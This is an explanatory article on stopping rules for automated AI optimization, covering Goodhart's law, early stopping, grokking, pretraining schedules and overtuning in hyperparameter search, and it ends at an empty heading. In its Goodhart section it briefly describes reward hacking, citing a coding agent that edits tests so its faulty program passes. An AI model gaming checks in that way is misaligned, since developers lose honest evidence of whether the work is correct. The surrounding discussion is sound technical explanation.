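# When automated optimization of an AI system should stop

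## What it means for an optimization process to stop

In automated optimization, a program improves an AI system in many small steps, guided by a numerical score. The most familiar example is training a neural network, in which the program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors on example data. Other programs search over hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the size of each training step. More recently, developers have let AI agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps) rewrite their own instructions or run experiments on other models. Each of these processes can continue as long as someone pays for the computing, but past some point more steps waste money, fit the system to chance variation in the score, or make the system worse while the score still rises.

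### The loop and its score

All of these processes run a loop in which a program proposes a change to the system, scores the changed version, and keeps or rejects it. In Andrej Karpathy's open-source project *karpathy/autoresearch*, for example, an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats this overnight. The best-scoring version so far is the incumbent, and a new candidate has to beat it. Ordinary training follows this loop more loosely, since each step usually goes ahead whether or not it helps, and the new weights overwrite the old ones unless the software saves copies.

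A stopping rule determines after each round whether to continue. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines such rules so that the decision to stop at step n can depend only on the first n observations. This excludes the ideal rule of stopping at the peak, because a peak can be recognized only from later observations.

A separate difficulty is that the people running the optimization usually cannot directly measure what they actually want, which is called the true objective. The program instead optimizes a measurable score, called the proxy objective. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of wanting a language model's answers to be helpful and factually accurate. Judging that takes careful human checking, so the company trains a reward model to predict human preferences and optimizes against its predictions. OpenAI adds that even human preferences can fail to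 capture what people care about. Outside AI, too, one proxy can be measured by another. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe how institutions that want good scientists end up measuring impact, and then measure impact by counting citations.

Developers guard against part of this problem by holding data back from training. They use a validation set, often repeatedly, to compare candidates, and a test set, which plays no part in training or selection, to measure the result. The validation score is usually a better proxy than the training error, but it is still a proxy. The more candidates a program compares on the same examples, the more the best score tends to depend on luck.

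### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

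*Embedded Agency* (2019), following earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. It illustrates the mildest, regressional Goodhart, with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best. In extremal Goodhart, the search moves outside the range where the correlation held, and behavior there can change sharply with little warning. The basketball example also fits the other two. Thick-soled shoes raise a player's measured height without improving their play (causal Goodhart), and a player who knows the criterion may wear them on purpose (adversarial Goodhart). In AI, the usual term for getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, instead of by doing the intended task, is reward hacking. A typical case is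 a coding agent that edits the tests so that its faulty program passes.

How much damage a proxy does depends on its errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. In one case, which they call weak Goodhart, the goal rises with the measure and then levels off, so further optimization is useless but harmless. In strong Goodhart, very large discrepancies are common enough (the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's) that the correlation turns negative among the top candidates, and optimizing harder damages the goal. By their estimate, even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

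Those results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find a "benign" outcome in which the goal keeps rising even though the measure stops being informative among the top candidates. They also construct a case in which large discrepancies coincide with low values of the goal, and the goal collapses. So Goodhart's law alone doesn't determine when to stop. That would require knowing how the proxy's errors behave at scores the process has not reached yet, which nobody knows in practice.

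### Three reasons to stop

An optimization process may have reached the point where further gains no longer justify the resources they require. Establishing this requires estimating the resources the next round will use and the gain it will bring, both in the same unit.

The remaining gains may also be noise. Suppose three candidates all have a true value of zero, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The best of the three will score 0.85 on average, and the best of ten about 1.5, although nothing has improved. Measuring the same version again, or on fresh examples, shows how much the score varies by chance. A statistical test can turn that variation into a stopping rule.

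Optimization can also become harmful, when the proxy objective still rises while the true objective falls. This is called overoptimization. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models with human feedback, separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Under overoptimization, the true objective improves early in training and worsens later. (The boundary is not settled, since El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.) Testing on fresh examples reveals memorization but is much less effective at exposing a flawed reward model, because the same flaw will raise the scores on those examples too. Averaging over more of them makes the score more precise without correcting the error. Detecting harm therefore requires some measurement other than the proxy, such as people reading a sample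 of the outputs.

### The cost-benefit rule

Economics has a standard answer for the case where cost is the only concern: stop when the expected gain of one more step is below its cost. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked this out for a searcher facing a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs a fee to open. The searcher may stop at any time and collects only the best reward found. Weitzman gives every box a reservation price, the value z of the incumbent at which opening the box and leaving it closed are equally good. Ignoring delays, z solves

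c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the fee and X the unknown reward. The best strategy opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the incumbent exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 to develop, takes two periods at 10% interest, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. If the firm has already developed alpha and it saves 55, developing omega is worth 56, which is just enough to justify continuing. If alpha saves 100, developing omega is worth only 85.8, so the firm should stop. Whether the firm should develop omega therefore depends on how much alpha already saves.

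*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to machine learning. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings and uses it to choose what to try next. The search stops when no untried candidate's expected improvement is worth the resources needed to evaluate it. Someone still has to set the exchange rate between improvement and resources. For example, a developer willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 0.01 in accuracy values each second at 0.00001 in accuracy.

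Looking only one step ahead can end a search too soon. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which the payoffs are 1, 0, 2 and then zero forever. Someone who compares only the current payoff with the next stops at 1 and misses the 2. One-step comparison is reliable when, once it favors stopping, it will keep favoring stopping whatever happens next. An optimization run that stalls and later improves does not meet this condition.

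The more serious weakness is that Weitzman's rule depends on seeing a box's actual reward once it is opened. When a loop optimizes a proxy, scoring a candidate reveals only its proxy value, so the rule compares the resources used in searching with a gain that may not exist.

### An invented run

Two cruder rules are more common in practice: a fixed budget, which ends the run after a set number of rounds, and patience, which ends it after k rounds in a row without improvement. *EarlyStopping* in Keras, a widely used library for training neural networks, implements patience and ignores improvements smaller than a chosen minimum. Developers often combine the approaches. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), on systems that plan by repeatedly refining candidate actions, criticizes fixed budgets for allowing the same maximum effort on every problem. Its controller stops when relative improvement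 stays below a threshold for a whole window of iterations, so that one poor iteration cannot end the search, and it keeps a cap in case improvement never stalls. Xie and colleagues note that both fixed budgets and patience can stop too early or run evaluations that bring no benefit.

Suppose an agent keeps rewriting the instructions of a customer-service assistant. The proxy is an automatic grader's score out of 100. The true score is what experienced staff would give if they read every answer, which the company cannot afford to have them do. Each round of rewriting costs as much as one point of true score is worth to the company.

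| Round | Proxy score | Kept? | True score | Who stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | – | 60 | |
| 1 | 66 | yes | 65 | |
| 2 | 70 | yes | 69 | |
| 3 | 69 | no | 68 | |
| 4 | 68 | no | 66 | Patience rule, k = 2 |
| 5 | 74 | yes | 73 | All-knowing observer |
| 6 | 77 | yes | 71 | |
| 7 | 80 | yes | 66 | |
| 8 | 83 | yes | 60 | Fixed budget of 8 |

The patience rule ends the run during the lull and returns the version from round 2, with a true score of 69. The fixed budget returns the version from round 8, which has the highest proxy score but a true score no better than the starting point's. If one point is subtracted for each round, an observer who knew every true score in advance would stop at round 5, for a net value of 73 − 5 = 68, against 69 − 2 = 67 at round 2. Researchers use such an observer as a benchmark; Xie and colleagues call theirs "Hindsight". If two points were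 subtracted for each round, the observer would stop at round 2, so the best stopping point depends on the size of the deduction even when every true score is known.

No value of k stops this run at round 5. With k = 1 it ends at round 3, and with k = 3 or more it continues past the lull until the budget runs out, because the proxy improves in every later round. The cost-benefit rule does no better if its forecasts come from the proxy, because rounds 6, 7 and 8 each gain three proxy points, above the rule's threshold of one, while the true score falls by two, five and six.

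### Two errors, and what to return

Stopping too early gives up further gains, while stopping too late wastes resources and, under overoptimization, also damages the system. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a problem that penalizes both errors. Someone monitors a stream of measurements whose distribution will change at an unknown moment. An alarm before the change incurs a fixed penalty, and an alarm after it incurs a penalty equal to the time since the change. The monitor knows what the data look like before and after the change. But in the invented run, the proxy climbs in much the same way before and after round 5, so it gives no reason to raise an alarm. Stopping too early is also harder to notice afterwards than stopping too late, because nobody sees the results of rounds that were never run.

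Choosing which version to return, called output selection here, is a separate decision from when to stop. Statisticians also separate the two, and the textbook distinguishes the stopping rule from the "terminal decision rule", which determines what to do with the observations once they have ended. By default, Keras leaves the model with the weights from the last training step, and a developer has to turn on an option to restore the weights with the best monitored score. In the invented run, that option would still return the version from round 8.

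Good output selection can repair some late stops. If the company had saved all six versions that the loop kept and paid staff once to read a sample of answers from each, the staff would probably have picked the version from round 5, and the three extra rounds would have cost only money. The patience rule stopped before round 5, so a review could not have recovered that version.

The three ways of stopping in the table differ mainly in the information they use. The fixed budget uses only the round number, the patience rule uses the history of the proxy, and the observer uses the true scores, which no real process has. In real systems, a line of code, a second model, the system being optimized, or a developer watching a curve may decide when to stop. For each system, we should therefore ask who or what makes that decision, and on what information.

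## Training a single model: early stopping on held-out error

In the oldest case, a few lines of code stop training based on the error on held-out examples, called the validation set. Developers usually train a neural network in many passes, called epochs, over the same examples. The training error keeps falling, but the validation error falls only while the network learns patterns that also hold for new examples, then rises as the network fits noise in the training data. Early stopping ends the run near the minimum validation error and restores the weights saved there.

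### Prechelt's criteria

Real validation curves are jagged, so the first rise in error is a poor signal to stop. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a practical guide from the late 1990s, plots a curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest point is at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 takes about seven times as long as stopping just after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowers the validation error by only 1.1%.

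Prechelt compared three families of stopping criteria. The first uses the generalization loss, the percentage by which the current validation error V(t) exceeds the lowest so far:

GL(t) = 100 × (V(t) / V_best(t) − 1).

The criterion GL₂ stops training once the held-out error is more than 2% above its lowest value so far. If the lowest error was 0.200 and the current error is 0.206, the increase is 3%, so GL₂ stops training, while GL₅, which has a 5% threshold, lets it continue.

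The second family tolerates such a loss while the training error is still falling quickly, on the reasoning that the network may yet recover. It measures progress over the last five epochs,

P(t) = 1000 × (average training error / lowest training error − 1),

and stops when the progress quotient GL(t)/P(t) exceeds a threshold. With a generalization loss of 3, an average training error of 0.102 and a lowest of 0.100, P is 20 and the quotient is 0.15, well below the lowest threshold that Prechelt tried (0.5).

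The third family, UP, counts successive rises in validation error, whatever their size. UP₄ stops training when the error has risen at four successive checks, five epochs apart. The patience rule in Keras is slightly different because it counts checks since the best score, whereas under UP a single fall resets the count, even if the error is still far above its minimum. All the criteria limited training to 3,000 epochs and returned the weights with the lowest validation error found before stopping.

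Prechelt did 1,296 training runs on 12 problems with 12 network layouts, and recorded where each of 14 stopping criteria would have ended each run. The table gives averages for five of the criteria, with time and test error relative to GL₂.

| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error of any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
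| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| UP₆ | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest criterion therefore takes about four times as much training as the fastest and reduces test error by about 4%. Prechelt recommends a fast criterion unless that small improvement is worth the extra time. Even with the fastest criteria, about a fifth of training time came after the version that was returned. The networks were small, with at most 7,200 examples per problem, so the exact tradeoff between training time and error probably doesn't carry over to modern models.

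### Why stopping early limits overfitting

Linear regression shows the mechanism. Suppose a model predicts a quantity from two features, each multiplied by a weight, and gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The first feature varies a lot across the examples and the second hardly varies at all. The eigenvalue λ of each direction measures this spread, and here λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01. With step size η, every step closes a fraction ηλ of the gap between a weight and its least-squares value, which is the value that fits the training data best. After t steps the weight has covered a share

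s = 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of the distance. With η = 0.5, ten steps cover 99.9% of it in the first direction and 4.9% in the second.

Noise does the most harm in the slow direction. It typically moves a least-squares weight by √(σ²/(nλ)), where σ² is the noise variance and n the number of examples. Let σ²/n = 1 and let the true weights be 20 and 5. The first least-squares weight is then typically off by 1 and the second by 10, which is twice its true value. For a true weight w, each direction adds

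λw²(1 − s)² + (σ²/n)s²

to the expected squared error on new examples, beyond the noise that no model could predict. The first term is the squared bias, which shrinks during training, and the second is the variance, which grows.

| Steps | Distance covered, direction 1 | Distance covered, direction 2 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 400.25 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 2.5% | 1.57 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% | 1.23 |
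| 45 | 100% | 20.2% | 1.20 |
| 200 | 100% | 63.3% | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 1.99 |

The best time to stop is around step 45, when the model has fitted nearly all of the first direction and only a fifth of the second. Held-out error changes very little near that point. Stopping at step 10 instead raises it by only 0.03, which fits Prechelt's finding that much longer training reduces error only slightly.

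Early stopping is therefore a form of regularization, a term for methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, also shrinks the weights most in directions with small eigenvalues. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) proves error bounds of the same form for both methods, with the sum of the step sizes in place of the inverse penalty. The match is not exact, and the best-stopped run and the best-tuned ridge penalty can differ in accuracy. KL penalties, which discourage a language model from moving far from its starting point, also act somewhat like early stopping.

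### Stopping times computed from the data

Examples held out for validation cannot be used to train the model, so statisticians have looked for stopping times that need no held-out data.

*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares gradient descent on a sample with a hypothetical run on the whole population from which the sample was drawn. Both start from zero. The population run converges to the true function, while the sample run usually converges to an overfitted one, so the gap between them grows. With m examples and a constant step size, stopping after about m^(1/(2r+2)) steps, where r describes how smooth the true function is, balances this gap against the population run's remaining distance from the true function. For r = 1/2, that means 10 steps for a thousand examples and 100 for a million. With high probability, the error then shrinks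 at least as fast as m^(−r/(2r+2)) as m grows, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is not the best possible. The bigger practical problem is that people training a model are unlikely to know r.

Raskutti and colleagues replaced this unknown with quantities that can be estimated from the training data, namely the noise variance σ² and the eigenvalues λ̂ᵢ of a matrix of similarities between the n training inputs. If η now stands for the sum of the step sizes so far, their rule (rearranged) stops just before the first step at which

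σ² × (1/n) Σ min(1, ηλ̂ᵢ) > 1/(4e²η).

The sum on the left roughly counts the directions the model has already fitted, so the left side estimates the variance. The right side is proportional to a bound on the remaining bias. In simulations with 10 to 300 examples, repeated 10,000 times at each size, this rule gave a lower average error than holding out half the data when there were more than 50 examples. The rule assumes that the true function belongs to a known class, and Raskutti and colleagues say a hold-out set might be more robust when that assumption is wrong.

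Later work has kept to similar settings. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, derived another rule that needs no validation set. In simulations it performed about as well as cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, estimate the stopping time before training begins. They also compare the estimated error at that time with the error after unlimited training, to see whether stopping early is worthwhile. Their theory covers linear models, and they apply it to neural networks only by fitting a linear layer on top of a network's features.

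### When held-out error improves again

Two well-known findings show that the best version can come long after a patience rule would have ended the run.

Test error can fall, rise and then fall again as training continues, a pattern called double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers of different sizes after giving some of the training images wrong labels. Test error kept falling for the smallest networks and followed the usual U-shape for medium ones. Large networks showed double descent, in some cases ending with a lower test error than at the first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that test error peaks when the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit almost perfectly is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises that number, so a large enough network can move past the peak.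 They concluded that early stopping helps only in a fairly narrow range of model sizes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that double descent with increasing model size, rather than training time, was known three decades earlier and also occurs in linear models.

A patience rule may have to wait thousands of epochs to see test loss fall again. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three networks on images with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest learned mainly the correctly labelled images for 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. The smallest network also overfitted, but it did not recover within a million epochs. Someone who saw only the rising part of the two curves would have had little basis for continuing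 to train the largest network and stopping the smallest.

In some networks, held-out error hardly rises as training continues. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 1,400 randomly labeled pictures of cars mixed in among 7,000 training images. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper ones reached their best test accuracy after they had memorized every car, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. For a simpler class of models, they proved that either outcome is possible, depending on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that provides room to memorize exceptions. They leave open how real networks reach the favorable balance. I think this is good evidence against stopping early by default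 in large image classifiers, though the datasets were small and we can infer little from them about other tasks.

Saving checkpoints and choosing the best one afterwards does not always remove the error peak at intermediate model sizes. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), it removed the peak when the training set had 3,000 collision events, but a peak remained in a run with 150,000.

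The second finding, grokking, is more extreme. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Validation loss was rising for most of the first 100,000 steps, so any ordinary patience rule would have ended the run with a model that had only memorized. The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize, and with more data, training and validation accuracy stayed closer together. On some other operations, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the problems.

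Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, calculated the length of the plateau in a model with one informative feature and many irrelevant ones. The model quickly fits the training labels using the irrelevant features, but takes time proportional to 1/ε to learn the informative one, where ε is that feature's strength. If the feature is ten times weaker, the plateau is roughly ten times longer. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, greatly reduced the amount of data needed. Gning and Dohmatob show that grokking can happen without weight decay, and that too much of it can keep the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. Their formulas can predict when waiting will help, but only for someone who already knows ε.

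### Pretraining: a run length planned in advance

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, note that this usually takes only about one pass over the data. The model's loss on each new batch is therefore already close to a held-out measurement, and the model has much less opportunity to memorize. Amari, Murata and colleagues showed in the 1990s, for an idealized class of networks, that early stopping gains little when examples are very plentiful, even if training stops at the optimal time.

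Delayed generalization may still occur in pretraining. Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that benchmark performance often improved well after the loss on related training text had levelled off. The delay varied by kind of text, so the whole model did not generalize at once. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the benchmark scores were measured after extra fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from pretraining. In their own much smaller models, accuracy on five points of grammar rose first for phrases that had appeared word for word in the training text, and later for phrases that had not. This happened within the first 2,000 steps, so it is no reason to extend a full-length run. Still, both results suggest that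 a flat training loss is poor evidence that a model has nothing left to learn.

In practice, developers mostly choose the length of a training run before it starts. They use smaller runs to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from model size and amount of data, and then use these to divide a computing budget between the two. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) gives the standard compute-optimal figure as 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. This ratio is meant to make the best use of a fixed training budget, and models can keep improving beyond it. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. The paper tests budgets from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter.

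The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also ties developers to a plan. Under the common cosine schedule it follows

η(t) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T)),

after a short warmup, and reaches zero at step T. As *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) explains, T must be fixed in advance. Someone who halts such a run halfway gets a model whose learning rate is still at half its peak, which is usually worse than a model from a run planned to be that short.

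A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, loosens this commitment. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and then drops, and the drop can begin at any point in the constant phase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the new standard for large-scale pretraining and puts the drop in the last 10–20% of steps. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) lists systems from DeepSeek and Kimi among those trained with it. Developers can also branch several finished models from one long run. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), the model for each training budget starts from a saved checkpoint of a shared constant-rate run, and the learning rate drops over the last 10% of that budget.

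The schedule also suits projects that begin without a settled budget. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a 2-billion-parameter model cheaply, describes such projects as common. The team still has to decide in advance when to end the run, because the final drop in the learning rate takes time. In the *Puro-2B* experiments, a longer drop worked better for longer runs and for higher peak learning rates, and the final recipe spread the drop over 960 billion tokens. The loss usually falls quickly once the drop begins, so a patience rule applied during the constant phase could stop training when the loss has leveled off only because the learning rate is high.

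## Hyperparameter search: how long to keep trying settings

Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, the size of a network and the patience of an early-stopping rule. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program chooses these settings. It trains a model with one combination of settings (a configuration), scores it on validation data, and then tries another. Some AutoML systems also search over learning algorithms, such as decision trees and neural networks. Each trial usually means training a model from scratch, so a search of 200 trials can require a lot of computation.

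### Bayesian optimization

The simplest method, random search, draws each configuration without regard to earlier results. Bayesian optimization uses those results to choose the next trial. It starts with a handful of random trials and fits a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, to their scores. For any untried configuration, the surrogate gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near configurations already tried and larger far from them.

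An acquisition function uses these two numbers to decide what to try next. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues, 2025) uses the lower confidence bound, μ − κσ, with κ = 2 in its main experiments. Suppose configuration A has a predicted error of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and B has 0.18 with 0.04. Their bounds are 0.13 and 0.10, so the program tries B, which has a higher predicted error but could turn out much better. If B scores 0.19, refitting the surrogate shrinks the uncertainty around B, and the program probably tries A next. Expected improvement, another common acquisition function, is the quantity that Weitzman's rule compares with the fee for opening a box.

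Nothing in this loop determines when it should end. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, Wilson (2024) observes that the vast majority of searches run until they use up a budget fixed in advance. Georgiou and colleagues call the choice of stopping point an open question, and ended their own searches when the next candidate was nearly identical to an earlier one. That works for their noiseless test functions, but training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually gives different scores.

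### Successive halving and Hyperband

A search can try more configurations on a fixed budget if it stops training poor ones early. Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best, trains those for longer, and repeats. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 81 configurations and a reduction factor of 3. All 81 train for one unit of time, the best 27 for three units, the best 9 for nine, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for 81. Each round takes 81 units, so the total is 405 if every round starts training afresh. Training all 81 configurations for 81 units each would take 6,561.

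Successive halving can eliminate a configuration in the first round that learns slowly at first but would have finished best. Grokking is an extreme case of late improvement. Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, in "brackets". Each successive bracket starts with fewer configurations and trains each for longer. With the same maximum of 81 units, Hyperband's formula gives five brackets.

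| Bracket | Configurations at the start | Units of training for each in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 |
| 2 | 34 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 81 |

The last bracket stops no configurations early, so it is just random search. It takes about a fifth of the total time here, so even if the other four brackets find nothing useful, Hyperband is only about five times slower than random search. *DEHB* (2021) describes the general form of this guarantee. It also notes that Hyperband draws its configurations at random, without using the results of earlier ones, so Bayesian optimization can overtake it in longer searches.

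Both methods decide when to stop training a configuration, not when to stop the search. *Hyperband* (2016), the original paper, analyzes a version whose budget keeps growing, but recommends a fixed budget in practice.

### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied what happens when a search goes on improving a noisy validation score. They define overtuning as the test error of the current incumbent minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. To compare different tasks, they divide this by the largest improvement the search had achieved:

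relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of first configuration − lowest test error of any incumbent).

Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 0.20, a later incumbent reaches 0.15, and the final incumbent has 0.17. Overtuning is then 0.02 and relative overtuning is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the search lost 40% of what it had gained. If the final incumbent had a test error of 0.22, relative overtuning would be 1.4, and the first configuration would have been the better choice. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

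A gap between validation and test error does not by itself mean overtuning. If every configuration's validation error is 0.03 below its test error, the ranking is still correct, so the search picks the right configuration.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed seven published collections of search results: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1, and the data behind *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). All seven record both validation and test performance, and the reanalyzed searches were random or could be replayed as random. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and 10% had severe overtuning. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling data more than half of runs showed some overtuning and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

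These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which test performance improved by less than 0.001. Schneider and colleagues left those out because dividing by a number close to zero gives meaningless results. The 10% with severe overtuning is therefore about 6% of all runs. But the share of searches that did harm could be higher, because the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration was the best and the search then moved to a worse one.

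To find out what makes overtuning more likely, they fitted statistical models to 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, all on two-class problems. The learning algorithm mattered most. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for elastic net, a simple linear model. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds were roughly half as high. According to the fitted coefficients, the odds about double over the first 250 trials and then hardly change up to trial 500, so halving such a search would do little to prevent overtuning.

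Other experiments found less overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 trials, and no method overfitted enough to make early stopping necessary. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) chose configurations directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, with 30 random configurations per search. Choosing on the test set inflated the results, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main analysis, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, choosing on the validation set led to the same configuration as choosing on the test set in almost half of the searches. However, a search with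 only 30 trials has few chances to find a lucky score.

A developer with a test set can check for overtuning directly. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, compares searches capped at 25, 50, 100 and 200 configurations. It flags a dataset if raising the cap above 25 improves the validation score but worsens the test score. If the developer uses these test scores to choose the cap, the test set becomes another validation set.

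### Stopping when the remaining gain is within the noise

Several stopping rules rely on regret, which here means the gap between the validation error of the best configuration found so far and the lowest validation error any configuration could achieve. That lowest error is unknown during a search, so the rules use an estimate from the surrogate model.

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, started from the observation that reducing regret to zero may be pointless. If the validation error of every configuration is within ε of its true error, and the regret is r, then the incumbent's true error exceeds the best possible true error by at most

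2ε + r.

Once r is about as small as ε, the noise in the validation score dominates and further searching has little to offer.

The rule estimates r, the largest plausible improvement, by taking an upper confidence bound on the error of the best configuration tried and subtracting the lowest lower confidence bound anywhere in the search space. The threshold, ε, is the standard deviation of the cross-validation estimate. With ten folds (ten ways of dividing the data into training and validation parts), the variance of that estimate is about 0.21 times the variance of the scores across folds. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across folds, ε is √0.21 × 0.02, or about 0.009. If the best configuration's error is at most 0.158 and no configuration is likely to get below 0.150, r is 0.008, which is less than ε, so the search stops.

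The bound on r holds with high probability if the surrogate's confidence intervals are accurate, which depends on how the program fits the surrogate. When Makarova and colleagues fitted it only to the best 20% of trials, the bound was more often too low and searches stopped too soon, so they used the best half instead. The estimate of ε is also questionable. Makarova and colleagues call their variance formula unbiased, but Schneider and colleagues cite a proof that no unbiased estimator of this variance exists.

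Makarova and colleagues tested the rule by tuning XGBoost and random forests, both based on decision trees, on 19 small datasets, with 200 trials per search.

| Stopping rule | Time saved, XGBoost | Rise in test error, XGBoost | Time saved, random forest | Rise in test error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makarova and colleagues | 14% | 0.3% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Patience, 50 trials | 50% | 2.1% | 50% | 1.5% |
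| Patience, 10 trials | 84% | 5.1% | 84% | 3.1% |

The increases are relative, so a 5.1% increase would take a test error of 0.100 to about 0.105. Their rule is cautious, and a developer whose trials need a lot of compute might reasonably prefer the patience rule. On average, every rule they tested gave a slightly higher test error than running all 200 trials. Stopping early lowered the test error on some datasets, but its main benefit in these experiments was saving time.

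Schneider and colleagues also tried this rule on searches with five-fold cross-validation. Where overtuning occurred, the rule reduced it by about a quarter, which they call a comparatively small effect. They suggest that cross-validation had already removed much of the overtuning, and that stopping early can also keep a search from finding configurations that really are better.

Without cross-validation, the developer has to choose the threshold. Makarova and colleagues tested this on four datasets with 50 searches each. With a threshold of 0.01, all 200 searches stopped early, 41 of them with a true regret above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.0001, only 112 stopped early, 12 of them wrongly.

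### Stopping close to the optimum

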